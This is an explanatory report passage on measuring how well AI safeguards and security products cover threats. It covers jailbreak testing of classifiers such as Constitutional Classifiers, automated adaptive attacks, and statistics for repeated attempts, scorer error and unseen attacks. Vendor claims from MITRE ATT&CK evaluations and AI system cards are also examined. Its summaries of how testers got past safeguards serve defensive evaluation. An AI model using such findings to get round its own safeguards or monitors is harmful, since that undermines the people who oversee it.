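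In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that expert human testers at the UK AI Security Institute broke every system they tried, but the time they needed varied greatly. In one comparison, getting past safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. For a strong control, how long skilled testers need is therefore more informative than whether they eventually succeed.

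FAR.AI's July tests predate GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan runs using its own private tests, includes newer models. In November 2026, it put the chance that a single attempt would break the chemical-weapons safeguards at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The chance of at least one success grows with repeated attempts, as it does with repeated paraphrases, and 50 independent attempts at 1.4% each would succeed at least once about half the time. A map should therefore give the rate measured after several attempts as well as after one.

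### Constitutional Classifiers: a narrow claim tested at length

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are input and output guardrails. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples that language models generate from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that in an estimated 3,000 hours or more of testing on an early version, nobody had found a universal jailbreak that drew out answers to most of the forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

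Over two months, 183 testers attacked a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with cash rewards on offer. They needed one approach that worked on all ten forbidden questions. The claim therefore did not rule out attacks that worked on only some of the questions, and it did not cover other kinds of harm. It also applied to a version that blocked too many harmless requests for Anthropic to sensibly deploy.

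Anthropic then built a more practical version. It cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of real users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. But human testers had spent their 3,000 hours on the earlier version, so their results did not automatically apply to the new one.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the new version for a week. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge, and four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The 4.4% was an average over prepared prompts, so it could not have ruled this out. Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 that May. Timm and colleagues note this deployment and attribute the strongest safeguards in their tests to more than a year of repeated improvement.

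The original output classifier judged each response without the rest of the conversation, which attackers could exploit. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that reads the response in context. A first check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second check that uses more. The system also draws on the model's internal activations. It refused 0.05% of real traffic, and testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours.

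That result, too, applies only to the attackers who took part. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported that a fully automated adaptive attack had found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. FAR.AI left this kind of attack out of its leaderboard. The attack triggered a very large number of blocks before it succeeded, so a company that looks for repeated blocks across conversations may be able to stop it, even if the classifier misses the final attempt.

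## Turning test results into a number for each category

Tests on known attacks, paraphrases, unseen types and adaptive attackers can give very different results for the same control, and a map has to turn them into figures that a reader can use. An invented company has one category on its map, help with fraud, and one filter for it. The team has tested the filter on three kinds of harmful request and estimated how much of the harmful traffic each kind makes up:

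| Harmful requests | Caught | Recall | 95% interval | Share of harmful traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known forms | 285 of 300 | 95% | 92% to 97% | 60% |
| Paraphrases | 140 of 200 | 70% | 63% to 76% | 30% |
| Unseen types | 40 of 100 | 40% | 31% to 50% | 10% |

These are Wilson intervals, which give the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well and which work even for small samples.

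The only category has a control, so by category count the map is 100% covered. To estimate what the filter will catch in use, the team weights each recall by its share of the traffic:

0.60 × 95% + 0.30 × 70% + 0.10 × 40% = 82%

An attacker who discovers that the filter is weakest on unseen types will send only those, and the filter will catch 40% of them.

The 82% is accurate only if the traffic shares are. If half the harmful requests were unseen types, 30% were paraphrases and 20% were known forms, the same filter would catch 60%. Sampling error in the three recall figures moves the average by less than three points either way, so the mix matters far more, and it is harder to measure. A team that estimates the mix from the requests its filter blocked will get it wrong, because the filter blocks 95% of known forms but only 40% of unseen types. Unseen types would seem to make up 5% of the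 traffic instead of 10%, and the team would calculate a recall of 86%. The team can correct this by dividing the number of blocked requests of each kind by the recall for that kind, but only for kinds it has tested. If the team publishes the three recall figures beside the average, readers can apply their own mix.

On a map with many categories, the lowest figure tends to be too low. If ten controls each catch 80% of harmful requests and a team tests each one on 20 requests, the lowest of the ten scores will typically be about 65% by chance. The team should therefore retest its lowest-scoring category on fresh prompts before publishing the figure.

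### Three attempts instead of one

A blocked attacker can try again. If the filter has a 40% chance of catching each attempt, regardless of earlier results, it has a 6.4% chance (0.4³) of catching all three of three attempts, so the attacker gets through at least once 93.6% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, sending an identical request three times leaves the attacker's success rate at 60%. In an intermediate case, the filter might catch every version of 30% of fraud schemes, but only one in seven versions of the rest. Its average recall is still 40%, but three attempts at one scheme succeed about 70% of the time. An attacker who learns from each block could succeed more than 93.6% of the time. If the company suspends accounts after the first block, however, the attacker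 might not get a second attempt.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how much an average can hide about repeated attempts. They gave 100 harmful prompts to Llama 2 under 49 settings, which controlled how randomly the model chose its words. Single attempts succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all the settings. But as the settings became more random, more prompts succeeded at least once in 49 attempts, because many that had almost never worked now had a small chance of working each time, which is often enough for one success in 49 attempts.

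It is therefore better to measure repeated attempts than to calculate their effect from a single-attempt rate. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of illicit assistance from AI agents, counts how many strategies it takes to break each scenario and estimates the share still unbroken after each strategy, using the Kaplan–Meier method from medical survival studies. Suppose the first strategy breaks four of ten scenarios, the testers run out of time on one of the other six, and the second strategy breaks one of the remaining five. The estimated share still unbroken is 6/10 × 4/5, or 48%. The method counts the abandoned scenario only for the strategy that was tried on it, and does not treat it as a defence that held.

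### What a perfect score allows

A control that misses nothing in a test can still have a substantial miss rate. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent tests is (1 − m)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tests, with no misses | Upper limit on the true miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
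| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answers. Timm and colleagues used this "rule of three" for the models they could not break. Some testers prefer a two-sided interval, which is a little wider and gives an upper limit of 17% for 20 tests and 1.2% for 300. A map should state which kind it uses.

The limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. The fraud filter in the first section missed none of the 20 stock prompts but missed 60% of the reworded ones, far above the 14% limit.

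A team can also work out in advance how many tests it needs. Timm and colleagues calculated how many samples an attacker would need to confirm that a jailbreak succeeds on at least 75% of requests. With 103 samples, the attacker would have an 80% chance of recognising a jailbreak that succeeds 85% of the time, and a 5% chance of accepting one that succeeds only 75% of the time. By the same formula, a team that counts an implementation as caught only when recall is above 95% needs about 250 tests if the control's true recall is 98%. Many rows on published maps are based on far fewer tests.

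### Near-duplicates and the effective sample size

These limits assume that each test provides new information. If 300 prompts come from 30 templates with ten trivial variations each, and the control always treats the ten alike, the team has really run 30 tests. Timm and colleagues give a formula for this, which they used to avoid counting near-identical jailbreaks as separate discoveries:

N_eff = (Σw)² / (wᵀRw)

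Here, w is a list of weights and R is a table of similarities between every pair of items, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same). When every prompt has equal weight, the formula reduces to the number of prompts squared, divided by the sum of all the similarities in the table. In the example, each prompt has a similarity of 1 with itself and its nine variations, and 0 with the rest. The sum is 300 × 10 = 3,000, and 300² / 3,000 = 30. With no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is therefore 9.5%, not 1%. If the similarity between variations were 0.5, the 300 prompts would count as about 55, and the limit would be about 5%.

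Slight similarity across a whole test set can reduce its effective size as much as obvious copies do. If every pair of the 300 prompts has a similarity of just 0.03, perhaps because one person wrote them all, the set is again worth about 30 independent prompts. Adding prompts from a second writer would help much more than adding more from the first, since even 3,000 from the same writer would be worth only 33.

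The similarity figures are hard to choose. Timm and colleagues divided the number of building blocks that two jailbreaks share by the number that appear in either. Ordinary test prompts have no such list of parts, so a team might use text similarity instead. But the figure should reflect how often the control gets both prompts right or both wrong, beyond what chance would produce, and a control can fail on two very different-looking prompts for the same reason. The team should treat the result as a rough correction and report the raw count beside it.

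### Estimating what nobody has found

Statisticians have two older methods for estimating how much a search has missed. Suppose a red team records 100 successful attacks, sorts them into kinds, and finds that 12 kinds appear only once. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen once by the total number of successful attacks, which gives 12%. This chance is called the unseen mass. It doesn't show how many kinds remain unseen, since one fairly common kind or a thousand rare ones could make up the 12%.

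Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, trace the formula to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good, who credited it largely to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma code. They also compare ways of putting an interval around it. One is:

N₁/n ± 1.96 × √(N₁ + 2N₂) / n

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice, and n is the number of finds. If eight kinds appeared twice in the red team's results, the interval runs from about 2% to 22%. This interval is approximate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee, proved by McAllester and Ortiz, that holds for any sample size but is extremely loose for small samples. With 100 finds and 95% confidence, its margin is 52 percentage points, and reducing it to five points would take roughly 10,000 finds.

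The method works only if the finds are independent draws from the same process and the data include repeats. If a bug bounty pays only for new kinds of attack, nobody will report the same kind twice, and the estimate will be 100% however thorough the search was.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same fraction to software releases. They treat each defect a user encounters as a draw from the user population, and estimate the probability that a user will encounter an undiscovered defect as the share of these encounters that involve a defect seen only once. They call this estimate an upper bound because some defects seen once are ordinary ones that happened not to recur, so the fraction is too high on average.

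The estimate is an upper bound only on average, so a team with one sample may get a number that is too low. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, 25 encounters gave a mean estimate of 29.3%, slightly above the true 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the truth in only 53% of the samples. That share rose to 89% with 100 encounters. A team that wants a bound should add a margin for sampling error, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest. The estimate also applies only to the software as it stands. Fixing one failure can expose others behind it, so the team needs new data after a fix.

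Capture–recapture, the other method, comes from counting animals. Two red teams search the same system separately. One finds 30 kinds of successful attack, the other finds 24, and 15 kinds are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 30 kinds, so it probably found about half of all the kinds there are, which suggests a total of 48. Chapman's version of the formula, which *Context Engineering* (2026) applies to reviews of AI-assisted work, corrects for small numbers:

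(30 + 1)(24 + 1) / (15 + 1) − 1 ≈ 47

The teams found 39 different kinds between them, so about eight remain to be found. A standard 95% interval for the total runs from the 39 already found to 57. The formula gives an estimate even with very little data. In *Context Engineering*, one reviewer found no defects and another found 12, and the formula returned a total of 12, which implies that no defects remained. Two reviews with no overlap can't establish that.

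Capture–recapture assumes that the searches are independent. If both teams start with the same well-known jailbreaks, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested how serious this can be by comparing incomplete records to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken, including those missing from every log, in runs where the true count was known. When the records included the final state of the agent's environment, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting them as failures gives 269 of 300. With only two activity logs, which lost entries in the same outages, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs. These estimates were 54 actions too low on average, in runs of roughly 330 actions.

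In simulations, Theodoro also found that the method can fail without any sign of it in the output. A team therefore has to look at how the searches worked to judge whether they were independent. Two red teams that read the same papers resemble the two activity logs, and pairing human testers with an automated search would probably be safer.

The result also depends on deciding correctly whether two finds are the same kind. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples can create "ghosts". A laboratory error makes one animal look like a new one, nobody recaptures it, and the population estimate rises. If the red teams described five of their 15 shared kinds differently and counted them as separate, the estimate would rise from 47 to 69. Labels that are too broad create false matches, which lower the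 estimate.

None of these estimates puts an upper bound on what an attacker could find by searching elsewhere. The 12% is the chance that the same testers, working in the same way, will next find something new, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who tries something they never considered. Capture–recapture likewise leaves out any kind of attack that neither team could have found. The estimates are still useful for deciding whether to continue a search, because a high unseen mass is good evidence that the testers stopped too early.

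### When the scorer is wrong

All these figures also depend on a person, or more often a program, correctly judging whether each attack succeeded. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a testing program that reported many successful jailbreaks. Most were refusals that the scorer counted as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase.

They show how easily this can happen when real successes are rare. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 attacks succeed. The scorer recognises 90% of the successes (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 30% of the failures:

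| | Attacks | Scored as successful |
|---|---|---|
| Really succeeded | 50 | 45 |
| Really failed | 950 | 285 |
| Total | 1,000 | 330 |

Only 45 of the 330 reported successes, about one in seven, are real. The reported attack success rate is 33%, but the true rate is 5%. Noumi and colleagues give the 90% and 30% as rough values for scorers that look for telltale phrases, not as measurements.

A second scorer that checks only the positives can raise the share of reported successes that are real. If it recognises 85% of real successes and wrongly passes 10% of failures, that share rises from 14% to 57%. This holds only if the two scorers make their mistakes independently. Two prompts to the same language model will tend to fail on the same responses, so the second scorer should be a different model or check a different kind of evidence.

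A team that has measured its scorer against human judgements can correct the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here, the estimated true rate is (33% − 30%) / (90% − 30%) = 5%. When the scorer is poor, a small error in its false-alarm rate can change this estimate a lot. If the false-alarm rate were 28% instead of 30%, the same reported rate would imply a true rate of 8%.

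Timm and colleagues' automated scorer missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks, but it was much better overall because it wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed ones as successes. If 5% of attacks succeeded, it would report about 6%, and 64% of the reported successes would be real. If 50% succeeded, it would report only 39%. The scorer can therefore make a strong control look slightly worse than it is and a weak one look considerably better.

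The error rates may also differ between the systems being compared. Timm and colleagues' scorer had similar error rates on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. But the labelled responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 included no successful jailbreaks, so the researchers could not measure how often the scorer missed successes on those two models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the scorer labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured success rates are still 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the scorer's mix of missed successes and false alarms differs between them. A tester should therefore publish both error rates for each system, not just overall accuracy.

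Some attempts produce no usable result, such as when the call fails, the response is cut off or the scorer can't read the format. Noumi and colleagues report that testing programs often record these as failed attacks. That makes the control look better than it is, especially since a truncated or half-compliant response may well come from an attack that was working. If 10 of 100 attempts succeed, 70 fail and 20 have no usable result, the team should report an attack success rate of 10% to 30%. If the control itself blocked the response, however, the attempt should count as caught.

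### Comparing controls at the same false-positive rate

One guardrail catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 8% of harmless ones, while another catches 80% and flags 1%. These figures don't show which guardrail is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because the second might also catch 90% or more if its developer set it to flag 8% of harmless requests. To compare them fairly, a tester adjusts each guardrail's threshold until both flag the same share of harmless requests, such as 1%, and then compares recall. Karne and Biswas both did this in the tests described earlier.

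The harmless requests used to set the threshold have to resemble real traffic. *Beyond AUROC* tested four detectors that read a language model's internal activity, and one simpler baseline, on four models and 12 families of jailbreak. It first set each threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of instructions. One detector, MTK, then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on the model. On a second set of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. When the paper reset the thresholds using real prompts, MTK's average recall on Llama 2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The higher figure had depended on a false-alarm rate far above the intended 5%.

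The chosen rate can also decide which detector wins. These are the average recall figures on Llama 3 for MTK and for a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity:

| Detector | Set to flag 5% of harmless prompts | Set to flag 1% |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 68.3% | 41.6% |

MTK catches more attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, but the probe catches more than twice as many as MTK at 1%. AUC doesn't show this reversal, since MTK's is higher overall (0.962 against 0.938). It also doesn't show failures on particular attacks. For one family of jailbreaks on Llama 3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks at the 5% setting. On Llama 2, its recall for the same family rose from 11.4% to 100% as the measured false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%, so even a small difference between two detectors' false-positive rates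 could determine which one looks better. A map should state the measured false-positive rate and give recall for each type of attack at that rate.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues say two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each test measures that quantity accurately. Many published comparisons fail the first condition because they count attempts differently. In one, an attack called Generation Exploitation appeared more effective against a Llama 2 model than an attack called GCG, with success rates of 89% and 31%. But Generation Exploitation had 392 attempts at each harmful request, while GCG had one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

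Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They sent 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, without any jailbreak and with sampling set to be very random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on that model, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different scorers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who reports the best of many attempts should show that the attack works better than repeating the original request.

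The same 160 requests also fail the second condition. Some were not harmful, such as one asking how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, might do so in seven, and would not in two. The original study had reported a success rate of over 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and treated it as a failure to enforce the policy, even though a model could answer some requests without breaking any rule.

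## Published coverage claims compared with test results

Most people who see a coverage claim in an advertisement, product page or safety report can't rerun the tests behind it, but they can still check it for three problems. A later test of the same control may have given a much lower figure. The figure may be right for one test but worded as if it applied more widely. Or the publisher may give no detection rate, so readers can't tell a strong control from a weak one. A missing rate is a reason to ask for one, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

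### Claims that later tests contradict

The companies ProtectAI and deepset have released classifiers that detect prompt injection. According to Akhi, both report near-perfect accuracy on their own evaluation data. On Akhi's prompts, the three released versions scored between 73.0% and 93.6%. The deepset detector scored lowest, seven points above a filter that flags every prompt.

The same detector classified 115 of 116 prompts correctly (99%) on deepset's own public dataset. Its lower score elsewhere therefore contradicts the broad claim that it recognises prompt injections almost perfectly, but not a claim limited to deepset's data.

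Some published defences have done much worse on later tests. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally published with attack success rates near zero. Damianakis and Psounis recount that the rate rose above 90% for most of the 12 once the attackers adapted. The original figures may have been accurate for the attacks the developers tried, but the later tests contradict any claim that these defences stop attackers who adapt.

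SecAlign is a method for training models to ignore injected instructions. The SecAlign paper reported that a model trained on two simple types of attack also resisted stronger ones it had not seen. Adaptive attackers later broke the method's successor, Meta-SecAlign. This is good evidence against relying on the method, although it is not a direct retest of the original model.

The later figures also depend on the attacker. Attacks on Spotlighting and MELON succeeded about 50% of the time on AgentDojo in the ASPIRE tests, but at least 95% of the time in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. A buyer who sees only the ASPIRE figures could still think these defences stop about half of all attacks.

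Some low attack success rates hold up under harder tests. Claude Haiku 5.5 held up well against the adaptive attackers in the AutoPI tests. Some systems, such as CaMeL, resist injected text because of their overall design, so an attacker gains nothing by rewriting the injection. A near-zero success rate is a reason to ask who attacked the control and how, but it isn't grounds for assuming that the developer is wrong.

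### "100%" in MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations

Conventional security has the longest history of claims that go beyond the tests behind them. In MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, vendors volunteer their products, and MITRE attacks an imitation company network using the methods of real hacking groups. Trifiletti, in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, explains that the team chooses the groups, studies public intelligence about them and rebuilds their methods into a realistic intrusion. The first round imitated APT3, the second APT29, and the third both Carbanak and FIN7.

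MITRE has never named a winner, and MITRE Engenuity, the foundation that ran the early rounds, stated that it did not rank products and that the tests concerned known attacker behaviour. Vendors still advertised their results as victories. Within minutes of the release of the Carbanak and FIN7 results, one vendor emailed Forrester, a market research company, to say it had "dominated" the evaluation.

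Most of the figures below come from Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025):

| Round | Participants | Detection across participants | Examples of vendors' claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | Average of 75% | SentinelOne: 108 of 109 steps, or 99% |
| 2023 | 30 | Average of 73% | Palo Alto Networks: a "perfect score"; CrowdStrike and Microsoft: 100% |
| 2024 | 19 | Two-thirds of vendors below 50% | Several vendors: 100% |
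| 2025 | 11 | Average of almost 100% | CrowdStrike and Sophos: 100% |

The averages can't show whether products improved, because MITRE imitates different attackers each year.

Of the three vendors that claimed 100% in 2023, Palo Alto Networks counted only steps for which its product had raised an alert, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft also counted steps that their products had only logged. As NetSPI's distinction between logging and alerting suggests, a log entry helps an investigator afterwards but may not alert anyone while an attack is under way.

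Even an alert for every step isn't necessarily a good result. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* gives the example of File and Directory Discovery, which means looking through folders. Employees do this all day, so a company may prefer a product that records the activity without raising an alert. Forrester also argues that a security product should, at a minimum, detect an attack modelled on a known group.

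#### The 2024 round

In 2024, MITRE tested products against two ransomware groups, CL0P and LockBit, and against North Korean malware for Apple computers. The three scenarios used 16, 31 and 14 techniques, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). That is at most 61 different techniques, about a quarter of the 227 now in the enterprise part of ATT&CK. Detecting all of them would not show whether a product can detect the rest.

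MITRE added harmless background activity that year and began counting false positives and alerts. MITRE quotes William Booth, who ran the evaluations, as saying that some vendors had "higher false-positive rates than detection rates". One vendor's product raised more than a million alerts across the three scenarios. When Forrester counted only alerts that products marked as high or critical, one vendor still had more than 5,000, while others had fewer than ten.

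Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* gives three likely explanations for a perfect score. The vendor may have shown only the favourable results, used settings that would be unrealistic in a real company, or treated the evaluation as a competition. Cynet's *Beware misleading claims about the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* accuses some vendors of comparing themselves only with chosen rivals, including companies that had not taken part. Cynet sells security products itself, so it had an obvious interest in discrediting its competitors, and Forrester did not say which vendor had done what. Their criticisms are good reasons to check a claim of 100%, but they don't prove that any particular claim was misleading.

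#### What Sophos's 100% meant in 2025

The 2025 round imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group. It was the first to include an attack on cloud services. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reports that vendors did not declare outright victory as they had in earlier years, but several advertised 100% results in specific categories.

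Sophos announced "100% detection" and "zero misses" across 90 sub-steps in the 2025 round. According to a footnote, the figure comes from the "Configuration Change" run. In the 2024 round, vendors had a day after the first detection tests to change their products, add new detection rules and retest. If the 2025 run worked the same way, Sophos's result shows that its product could detect all 90 sub-steps after its engineers had seen the attacks. A customer who wants to know how the product would handle a new attack needs the result from before any changes.

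The usual upper limit on the miss rate after a perfect score doesn't apply here, because vendors could correct their misses and the sub-steps came from only two scenarios. Palo Alto Networks makes a stronger claim about the two earlier rounds, saying it detected 100% at technique level without configuration changes.

MITRE grades alerts at three levels. A general alert only reports suspicious activity, a tactic-level alert identifies the attacker's broader aim, and a technique-level alert, the highest grade, identifies the technique or sub-technique. Sophos reached technique level on 86 of the 90 sub-steps, or 96%. Its 100% detection figure includes the other four because an alert of any grade counts as detection.

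The evaluation separately tested whether products would leave harmless activity alone. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that Sophos, Cybereason and Cynet all blocked some of it. Sophos also raised hundreds of alerts in the detection scenarios, while CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful in each. Forrester notes that fewer alerts did not necessarily mean a product had detected less, since some products combine related alerts into one case. A buyer needs to see the false positives alongside Sophos's 100% figure, although these results don't make that figure false.

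AI developers can also overstate what a classifier catches by training it on the jailbreaks it missed in a first test and reporting only the second. They should publish both results and test the retrained classifier on attacks it wasn't trained on.

#### Why vendors withdrew

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did not take part in 2025. Microsoft said it wanted to put its resources into its own security programme and new products. SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks gave similar reasons.

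Others in the industry suggested additional explanations. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, told Infosecurity Magazine that taking part required a lot of work, that MITRE might have made the test too difficult, and that a yearly forum where vendors helped set the test's aims had lapsed. A product manager at ManageEngine pointed to the new alert counts and cloud scenarios. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, which did take part, called the evaluations "vendor theater" and accused vendors of spending heavily on publicity instead of real improvements. Nobody outside the three companies can tell which reasons mattered most.

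The withdrawals make the 2025 average hard to interpret. Techzine argues that it was close to 100% because weaker participants had left. That is probably part of the reason, but vendors with some of the best earlier results had also left, and MITRE had changed the test. When participation is voluntary, an average covers only the companies that expected to benefit. Averages on AI safety benchmarks have the same problem if developers can choose which results to publish.

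MITRE set up an advisory council for ATT&CK in February 2026. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) describes PIVOT, a rival programme started by the British testing company SE Labs. Its participants include CrowdStrike, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks. SE Labs follows each attack from start to finish and distinguishes between a product that identifies an attack, one that interrupts it before serious harm, and one that detects it but lets the attacker continue. That would be a clear improvement on a single detection percentage. SE Labs plans to publish the results in January 2027, after the analyst firms Gartner and Forrester have examined the evidence.

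### Coverage claims without detection rates

Gray Swan sells AI red-teaming, monitoring, and input and output filters. In February 2026, it published a map of its products against ATLAS. The summary of Gray Swan's *Atlas map* (2026) has three headline figures:

| What Gray Swan counted | Covered |
|---|---|
| Tactics with direct coverage | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| "Key techniques" with direct coverage | 83% |
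| AI-agent techniques added in October 2025 | 6 of 14 (43%) |

Gray Swan defines direct coverage as "automated, production-ready" and partial coverage as "detection or services". It treats techniques that belong to traditional security or infrastructure as out of scope. The definitions describe what kind of product is available but set no minimum for how well it works, so a filter could count as direct coverage whether it caught 99% of the relevant attacks or 40%.

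Detection counts only as partial coverage, so direct coverage presumably means something else, such as blocking an attack or automatically testing for a weakness. If a testing tool finds that a customer's chatbot is open to prompt injection, someone still has to fix the chatbot, so a map that includes both testing and blocking products should mark them separately.

The 83% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many techniques are "key". The summary lists 66 techniques in the ATLAS release that Gray Swan used. If all 66 were key, 83% would mean 55 techniques, but if 24 were key, it would mean 20, or 30% of the full list. Leaving out techniques that a product can't address is reasonable, as it was for Expel's "structural zeros", as long as readers can see how many were left out.

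Gray Swan's 93% also depends on which release of ATLAS it used. The company marks 13 of the 14 tactics in that release, but ATLAS had 16 tactics by July 2026. Thirteen out of 16 is 81%, so the figure could fall by 12 points without any change to the products. A buyer who compared Gray Swan's 93% with Expel's 81% would conclude that Gray Swan covers more, although Expel also marks 13 tactics and only used the longer list.

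The summary gives no detection or false-positive rates beside these percentages, so it supports only the weakest claim on the ladder, that Gray Swan assigned its products to these categories. The products may still work well. Gray Swan already publishes measured attack success rates for AI models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, and adding similar measurements for its own products would make the map much more useful.

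Cisco's *MITRE ATT&CK® Coverage Map* shows which ATT&CK techniques its security products address. Cisco warns in a notice that visibility into a technique "does not ensure detection or protection against all occurrences" of it. Cisco adds that the map doesn't reflect the customer's settings, so a technique can look covered even if the customer has switched off the feature that would detect it.

Further down, however, the same documentation says purple cards mean that the selected products "protect you against the techniques" that chosen attackers use. A customer who looked only at the colours would reasonably expect protection, despite the warning. The map also charts the percentage of techniques covered, and customers can select Cisco products they have not connected to see how the figure would change. This helps with planning purchases, but a manager could easily mistake the hypothetical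 percentage for the current one.

The cards also have risk scores, based on Cisco's analysis of more than 100,000 incidents. The scores estimate how likely an attack is to cause financial damage if nobody stops it. They can help a company decide which techniques to test first, but they don't measure how often Cisco's products catch those techniques.

### What system cards report by category

System cards from AI labs are better evidence than either of these maps because they usually include measured rates. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant gives a separate score for each of eight harm categories, so readers can see which is weakest. The main risk is that readers will remember the summary and miss the conditions attached to each result.

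Test conditions can greatly change the measured success rate of an attack. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates prompt-injection results by environment, number of attempts and whether additional safeguards were on. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without the safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without the safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without them and 57.1% with them. A coverage map with only one cell for prompt injection could accurately list the attack success rate as either 0% or 78.6%.

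If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attackers would have reached 79% in eight attempts. They needed about 200, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

#### A good headline with weaker results beneath it

Simula, a Norwegian research institute, criticises how Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 summarises its results. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection and that the model's handling of self-harm had declined. Simula acknowledges that the card reports these declines, but objects that it gives them little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

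In the card's summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, at resisting attacks on agents. It also says Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. On tests of coding and computer use, however, Mythos 5 scored between the two earlier models.

A model can be the best on one benchmark and score worse than its predecessor on another, so Simula's findings don't contradict Anthropic's. But a coverage map that included only the Gray Swan result would omit the decline. The fairest entry would list each prompt-injection test on its own line, with the previous model's score beside the new one.

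Anthropic's summary for the later Mythos 5.1 is more direct about a weakness. It describes the safeguard results as "mixed" and reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. In longer conversations, the model did about as well as Mythos 5. The card also says that Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but how reassuring that is depends on how hard people searched for one.

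Some cards report a safeguard's drawbacks as well as its benefits. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

#### The same model in different products

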